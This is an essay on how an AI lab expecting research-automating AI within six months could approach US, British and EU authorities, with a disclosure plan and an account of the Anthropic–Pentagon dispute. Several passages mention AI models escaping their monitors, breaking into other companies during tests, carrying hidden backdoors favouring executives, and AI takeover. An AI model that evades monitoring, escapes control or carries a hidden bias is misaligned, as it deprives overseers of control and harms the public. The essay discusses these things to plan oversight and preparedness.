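| Kind of help | First choice | Second choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about spies, attack exercises | NSA | FBI | The NSA may have its own uses for the flaws it finds |
| A secure site | Energy | Pentagon | Officials may end up controlling access to the model |
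| Tests of hacking ability | NSA, with CAISI | UK AISI | The result may bring the model under the federal framework |
| Tests of help with weapons | Energy | CAISI | Lab staff without clearances may not learn the details |
| Tests of alignment | UK AISI | CAISI | Neither can make a rival take the same test |
| Rules for every developer | Congress | State legislatures | Probably too slow for a system due within a year |
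| A quick order to halt a model | Commerce's export-control bureau | The White House, to press for a voluntary halt | The bureau can use the same power against the lab that asked |
| Permission to coordinate | Justice | Congress | A favourable letter from Justice gives no immunity |
| Talks with other countries | State | Treasury | Both depend on the president's wishes |
| Preparation of critical systems | CISA | Treasury, for banks | CISA is short of staff |
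| Response to an escaped model | The Force and CISA | FBI | The incident may quickly become public |
| Help for displaced workers | Congress | Labor Department | The department cannot create new benefits |
| Limits on liability, or finance | Congress | Energy, for loans to power projects | There is little political support |

I put UK AISI ahead of CAISI for alignment because it has published detailed work on whether people can still monitor frontier models, while CAISI has stopped publishing. A new director and a larger budget could reverse that order within a year.

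### Britain, the European Union and international bodies

UK AISI can give an American lab a second opinion from testers who do not answer to the White House. Britain can provide evidence from those tests, but it cannot ease the race between labs because it has no authority over the lab's American rivals.

A US lab may need its own government's permission to use UK AISI's help. The June order against Anthropic's models covered foreign nationals wherever they were, and a similar order would shut out most British testers. A lab that plans to fall back on UK AISI if American agencies fail should ask the Commerce Department early whether sharing an unreleased model would need an export licence.

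The European Commission's AI Office is mainly a regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab can use one conversation with the office to clarify what it must report across the whole EU market. The Act's rules also already bind the lab's competitors when they sell in Europe, and the lab cannot easily get a binding rule like that in Washington. The lab should bring a lawyer and expect its answers to have legal consequences.

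International bodies can help less. The network of government AI safety institutes, which began in 2024, helps its members compare testing methods, so a lab could ask it to promote a test that several countries would accept. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, publishes companies' voluntary reports on how they manage AI risks. A United Nations scientific panel can help governments agree on the evidence. None of these bodies can inspect a lab or stop a model, so a lab with six months left should spend little staff time on them.

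### A lab with six months

Imagine that in mid-December 2026 a lab is about 70% confident that by mid-June 2027 it will have a system that can do most AI research. It has not yet decided whether to use that system to build the next one.

The lab should tell the NSA first, because security improvements take a long time and the NSA can help with them without a new law. The NSA's director answers partly to Clayton, the head of national intelligence, so the lab should brief Clayton's office the same day. That way, the White House hears the news from the lab and not from a rumour. The lab should contact CAISI that week.

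| Month | Whom the lab tells, and what | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NSA, Clayton's office and CAISI: the forecast, the reasons for it and the known security weaknesses | An attack exercise, a test plan, a Justice Department review of plans to share safety findings, and Commerce's answer about British testers |
| 2 | Senior members of Congress: the forecast, without technical details | A required wait before a new model helps to build the next one, and legal cover for coordinated delays |
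| 3 | CAISI, UK AISI and Energy: access to an early version on the lab's premises | Tests of alignment, hacking, research ability and help with weapons |
| 4 | The Force: the test results. Rival labs: safety findings only | The same tests and the same wait for every frontier lab |
| 5 | CISA, the FBI and computing providers: where the system runs and how to shut it down | A rehearsal of an escape, and a draft message for the US–China incident channel |
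| 6 | All the testers and the Force: results for the nearly finished system and the plan for using it | Written objections by a fixed date, before the system starts research |

The lab should disclose what the system is likely to do, when, and how confident the lab is in that forecast. It should withhold the training methods, which officials don't need to plan and which a rival could use. If the lab's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do, the forecast could move their price, so the lab should warn every official in writing not to trade on it.

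Some help would come too late even if the lab started promptly. Horizon notes that clearances for intelligence work can take a year or more, so the lab should look for people who already hold them. The government also planned a reserve of vetted outside experts, and an understaffed agency might borrow someone from it. The request to Congress in month 2 is unlikely to produce a law by June, but it is still worth making because the leaders of the new Congress will be setting their priorities in January and the Force's 120 days end in February.

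The request to the Force in month 4 is the least certain to succeed. Trump has opposed a slowdown, and the Force has no power to impose one. Test results would give the Force a better reason to act than a forecast would, and it could at least ask the accord's signatories to take the same tests. If it refused, the lab would know two months before the system was due that it could not count on its rivals to wait.

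Delay by the testers is the most likely problem. If the tests need eight weeks and repairs another six, the lab must have a tester in place by week 12 of the 26. Agreeing on access could easily take six weeks, so the lab has time for only one failed attempt. It should negotiate with CAISI and UK AISI at the same time. If it has no signed agreement by week six, it should stop waiting for either one.

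An agency may also be hostile. If CAISI refuses to test the system, the lab can use the second choices in the table and tell the relevant committees in Congress what it asked for and when. If an official threatens to use a voluntary disclosure to punish the lab, the lab should stop volunteering technical detail to that official, continue to report what the law requires and have its lawyers ask for limits in writing. It should not hide incidents, because that would endanger outsiders and destroy its credibility with every other agency.

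An agency's refusal to help doesn't make the system any safer, so the lab should decide in the first month what it will do if no outsider has tested the system by June. I think it should then not use the system for AI research until an outsider has tested it, even though the lab might fall behind a rival. It could reconsider if it had strong evidence that a less careful lab was about to start the same kind of research, but its managers should write down beforehand what evidence would be enough.

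### One contact or several

The Force could in theory act as a single point of contact. A lab would give its account to one office, fewer people would handle secrets, and two agencies would be less likely to make contradictory demands. Coordination is a problem. Anthropic had to deal with both the State Department and the Force over the visa applications, and a White House official mentioned coordination problems in connection with the plan to move CAISI's staff, according to Reuters.

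But a single contact can also block every request. If Clayton is busy or one of his co-leaders objects, the lab's request for a security exercise could be delayed by an argument about antitrust law. The Force also has too few technical duties of its own to replace the agencies, so its officials would have to pass the request to the NSA or CAISI anyway.

Asking agencies that operate independently makes it more likely that some help arrives. If CAISI and UK AISI each had a 60% chance of completing a test in time, and their delays were unrelated, asking both would raise the chance of at least one test in time from 60% to 84%. Asking two American agencies would help less, because a single White House decision could stop both. Asking more agencies also means that more people know the secret. If each agency had a 5% chance of leaking it, telling four would bring the chance of a leak to about 19%.

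I would therefore use the Force for incidents, which the lab has to report quickly, and for disputes between agencies. Technical work should go directly to the agency that does it. One senior person at the lab should keep a record of every disclosure and request, and send the Force a short summary each month. That keeps what the lab tells each agency consistent without giving the Force every technical detail or delaying the NSA's help until the Force approves it.

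## What can go wrong when a lab asks

A lab that followed the six-month plan would have told much of the government about its system by the fourth month, and it could not control what officials concluded.

### A request that starts a race

An official might ignore the lab's warning about alignment and ask how soon the country can have the system. Karnofsky feared in 2023 that governments leaned far too much towards this "competition" frame, in which the priority is to develop advanced AI first. He contrasted it with a "caution" frame, in which a furious race could leave everyone worse off, so the priority is time for safety work and negotiation.

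Some evidence suggests that officials would react like this. In 2024, a US government commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown by talking about winning. Overconfident talk of a coming American project could also lead other states to start their own, according to the forecasting study *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*.

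A lab that asks for help could set off a crash programme if it reveals that it is, say, six months from automating its own research. Officials can believe that AI will matter a great deal without knowing this about a particular company. The best counterargument is that officials already know AI is powerful, because the labs' chief executives say so in public and newspapers report what unreleased models can do, so one more private warning may change little. This is persuasive about officials' general interest in AI but less so about timing.

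In the table that Charbel Raphael posted, the US government's help cuts the estimated risk of AI takeover from 20% to 13%. Suppose that a race would raise it to 45%, the table's figure for a small, poorly supported team. Asking would then lower the overall risk only if the request had less than about a 22% chance of starting a race that would not have happened anyway. The inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a lab should care a good deal about how it asks. It could present evidence of what the system can do and evidence that it is hard to control at the same meeting, and ask for something specific so that officials have an alternative to speeding up.

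### From a contract to a state-run project

Officials can get control of the system without seizing the company. The forecasting study counts a project as led by the US government only if the government both decides when training starts and stops, and acquires the finished model to use as it likes. The study gives two examples that fall short. In one, the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and can halt it. In the other, the law requires a company to give the government a copy of any model with certain military abilities. Together, the two arrangements could meet the definition, although each looks like ordinary oversight or purchasing.

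A lab could gradually become a contractor on a state project, even if nobody ever proposed nationalisation. It might sell a model to the Pentagon, move its most sensitive work to a guarded federal site, and then give the government the power to stop training in exchange for the guards. The change would be complete once the government also had its own copy of the model.

The government could also become a part-owner of a lab. In June 2026, Trump said it might take stakes in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that such a partnership would be "a beautiful thing". Even a small stake would give the government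 a financial reason to want an early release, which is a conflict of interest if it is also supposed to judge whether the model is safe. A stake that small would not let officials stop a training run.

The Defense Production Act might allow more forceful intervention. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the president can make companies accept contracts that promote national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that took most of the advanced computing power for its own project would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

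### How likely a state-led project is

In the forecasting study, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming that somebody builds one in the United States by 2035. They then discussed their estimates in a three-hour workshop and revised them, but did not have to agree.

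On average, the participants put the chance of a state project at 34%. The experts' figure was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%. The participants divided the 34% among five forms of such a project.

| Form of project | Probability | How a lab would probably become involved |
|---|---|---|
| A group of labs under government leadership | 14% | It agrees to join |
| A single private contractor | 9% | It accepts a contract |
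| A government laboratory | 4% | It may lose staff and computing power |
| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% | It has no choice |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% | It has no choice |

The two forms that a lab would enter by agreement account for about two-thirds of the probability, so a lab that worries only about seizure overlooks the more likely route. The participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a state-led project.

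Researchers compiled a list of 35 past American technologies and recorded whether the government or private companies led each one. The government led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 40% of the general-purpose technologies, but only 23% of earlier advances in AI. Transformative AI arguably belongs in all five groups, so the chance that the government will lead it could reasonably be put almost anywhere between a quarter and three-quarters.

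There were only eleven participants, and their average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. The discussion barely changed anyone's mind. In 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that a government project would develop transformative AI at 13%.

The participants' reasoning is more useful to a lab than the number they gave. One reason they doubted that there would be a state project was that the government might act too late, because a system that speeds up research has few features that would attract attention. A lab that explains to the government what its system can do removes that obstacle to a state project.

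### Making a centralised project safer

Barnett and Scher grant that a state project could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous models. It would also end the race between American companies. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on centralisation, but proposes seven features that would reduce its risks.

| Feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make technical staff report dangerous abilities quickly, and protect those who dissent |
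| Pause protocols | Halt at set risk thresholds, and let either staff or leaders call an emergency pause |
| Board oversight | Give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse new training runs |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Keep the people who estimate the risk apart from those who manage it |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for stolen weights, military threats and internal power grabs |
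| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with international limits on AI |
| Automated research plan | Set limits on what AI systems may do in research |

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies adopted in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast warning achieves little if the person who receives it wants to carry on anyway.

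The board matters most because it could say no. Congress would have to give it that authority, and its members would need protection from dismissal, or a president could replace anyone who objected. A lab has much more influence over these arrangements before it hands over its model, so it should ask for the board to be set up first.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even a government that isn't running the project can want to use a model in ways the lab rejects, as happened to Anthropic in 2026. The two sides agreed on most of the facts below, which come mainly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

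Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block prohibited uses by technical means.

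In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not address what AI could do for surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

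Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The NSA was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model by April, according to news reports that the court cites.

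Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Neither side disputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

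The appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. In April, it refused to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down in the middle of an operation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026).

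On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse expected that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

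The Pentagon has a good argument for deciding how the military uses AI. Voters can remove the president who commands the armed forces but not the chief executive of an AI company, and Hegseth objected to a supplier having a "veto" over lawful operations. But this argument only justifies finding another supplier, not trying to cut Anthropic off from every firm that works for the military. Lin said the Pentagon could find another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer told the Washington court that the government could simply not buy the model (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

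The case shows that a lab seeking help can lose much more than the contract in question if it refuses the government on one subject. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a smaller lab might have gone bankrupt before either court ruled. Michael, who was involved in the case, now also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, to which the lab would take its test results.

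### Power that nobody can check

Anthropic's two restrictions, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, cover tools that could help a small group rule without anyone else's consent. Mass surveillance can identify opponents, and autonomous weapons can carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

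If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82%. These figures assume that people act independently, which real conspirators do not, but each job that AI takes over still removes a person who might have refused.

A request for help could make an authoritarian power grab more likely by bringing together, perhaps in secret, the executives who control the model and the officials who command the police and the army. Barnett and Scher list such power grabs among the ways an American national project could fail. They see a high risk that such a project would lock in a bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship.

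The danger can also come from the company. A few executives could train a model to secretly favour them and then supply it to the government. Michael's memo made a similar accusation against Anthropic, raising the possibility of "hidden biases or backdoors". The court in California found nothing in the record to explain how this would work with Claude, but a government is right to test for it in every model it buys, whichever company supplies it.

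Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so the argument depends on how plausible the mechanism is. The argument also applies to a lab that doesn't tell the government what it has. If a handful of executives control a transformative system and no official knows, power is already very concentrated, and no voter or judge can do anything about it. A request reduces the danger if it brings in people who can refuse and who don't all answer to the same person. Telling only one White House office adds hardly any check, because the people there do answer to the same person. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for preventing internal power grabs has a similar weakness, since a division inside the project would struggle to stop the project's own leaders.

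### Rules and offices that outlast their purpose

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he was nervous about most of the ways governments might get involved in AI, partly because they tend to focus on competition. He also thought people still knew very little about what the important situations would look like. He called governments "stickier" than companies because they find it much harder to get rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense. He wanted them to avoid premature commitments while building expertise, learning what other countries' AI could do, funding alignment research and improving the labs' security.

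His point about ignorance is weaker in 2026. In 2023, nobody had seen a model break into another company during a test or escape from its monitors. Regulators can now base rules on real cases of this kind, but they still know little about systems that do most of their developers' research.

Government policies on AI vary in how well they last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, but the next administration had reversed it by the end of January 2025. A lab that had built its plans around the order would have wanted it to be harder to reverse. However, California's SB 53 still uses the order's computing threshold.

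Statutes are harder to undo than orders. One of the two laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic dates from 2010, when Congress passed it because a global supply chain had left military systems open to attack. Sixteen years later, he applied it to an American company after a dispute over contract terms. Lin thought this was illegal, but Hegseth could try it because the law was still in force.

Karnofsky's caution therefore still holds for broad new powers, which a later official may use for purposes they were never meant to serve. It was never a strong reason not to ask for security or expertise, since he recommended both. Delaying decisions to keep options open has also become riskier. In 2023, a government could put off a decision for two years and probably lose little, but a lab that expects transformative AI within six months can't wait that long.

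### Conditions a lab could attach

A lab can reduce these dangers by attaching conditions to its request, but most of these conditions work only as long as the government complies with them.

| Condition | What the lab would ask for | How a government could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Officials may use the model and the results for one stated purpose | Another agency may demand the same material under its own powers |
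| End date | The arrangement lapses after, say, a year, and officials delete their copies | Officials still know what they have learned, and Congress can extend the arrangement |
| More than one branch | Congressional committees get regular reports, and a judge settles disputes | The executive can withhold information, and judges often defer to it on security |
| Publication | The public can read the agreement and the general results | Officials can classify them |
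| Independent assessors | Outsiders whom neither side can dismiss check both the lab and the officials | The government can refuse the assessors security clearances |

Conditions that exist only in a contract are the easiest to override. The government can usually cancel a contract whenever it wants, and Anthropic's experience shows that it can also act against a supplier that insists on the terms. A condition in a statute is stronger because the president can't repeal it alone. Even so, the law that Hegseth used required him to consider less intrusive measures, and the court found no sign that he had. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, so a lab with six months left cannot rely on the courts for a timely remedy.

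The most reliable conditions are those the lab can enforce itself. The lab can keep the model on its own machines, let government testers use it there, and withdraw access if they break the agreement. It can also publish the general terms before anyone has a reason to classify them.

Keeping the model in the lab's hands makes sense for testing but not for military operations. If the armed forces depended on a model that its maker could switch off, the Washington court's fear of a sudden shutdown would be reasonable. Anthropic's case in California was stronger because the company could not switch its model off. Before delivering a model for military use, a lab should assume that officials may eventually use it for anything they consider lawful, and decide whether it can accept that. Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts, so other suppliers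 face the same choice.

### Labs that write their own terms

Each of these conditions could also protect a lab from scrutiny it deserves. A narrow scope might keep inspectors away from the riskiest project, and an end date might let the lab wait out a regulator it dislikes. The public has good reason to worry about regulatory capture when a lab drafts the terms of its own supervision.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, thinks this is reason enough for the state to take over. He says Anthropic wants regulators to block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and he reads this as permission to harm fewer. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product does not make lesser harms legal, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable for them. But Ackerman is right to ask why a company should have any say in setting the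 threshold.

Nationalisation would replace one unaccountable group with another unless someone outside the project could check its work. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that every big change in information technology eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. This history is a reason to demand good evidence before the state takes over a company, but it doesn't prove that current worries about AI are mistaken.

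A better test of a condition is whether it limits what officials may do with a powerful model or what they may learn about its dangers. A lab has a legitimate interest in the first kind of limit, because it also protects the public, but a much weaker claim to the second. For example, a lab can reasonably refuse to let the Pentagon use a safety test's results to design weapons, but if it refuses to tell anyone that the model failed the test, it is protecting itself. Congress or a court should decide the cases in between, and the lab should keep reporting dangers while it waits.
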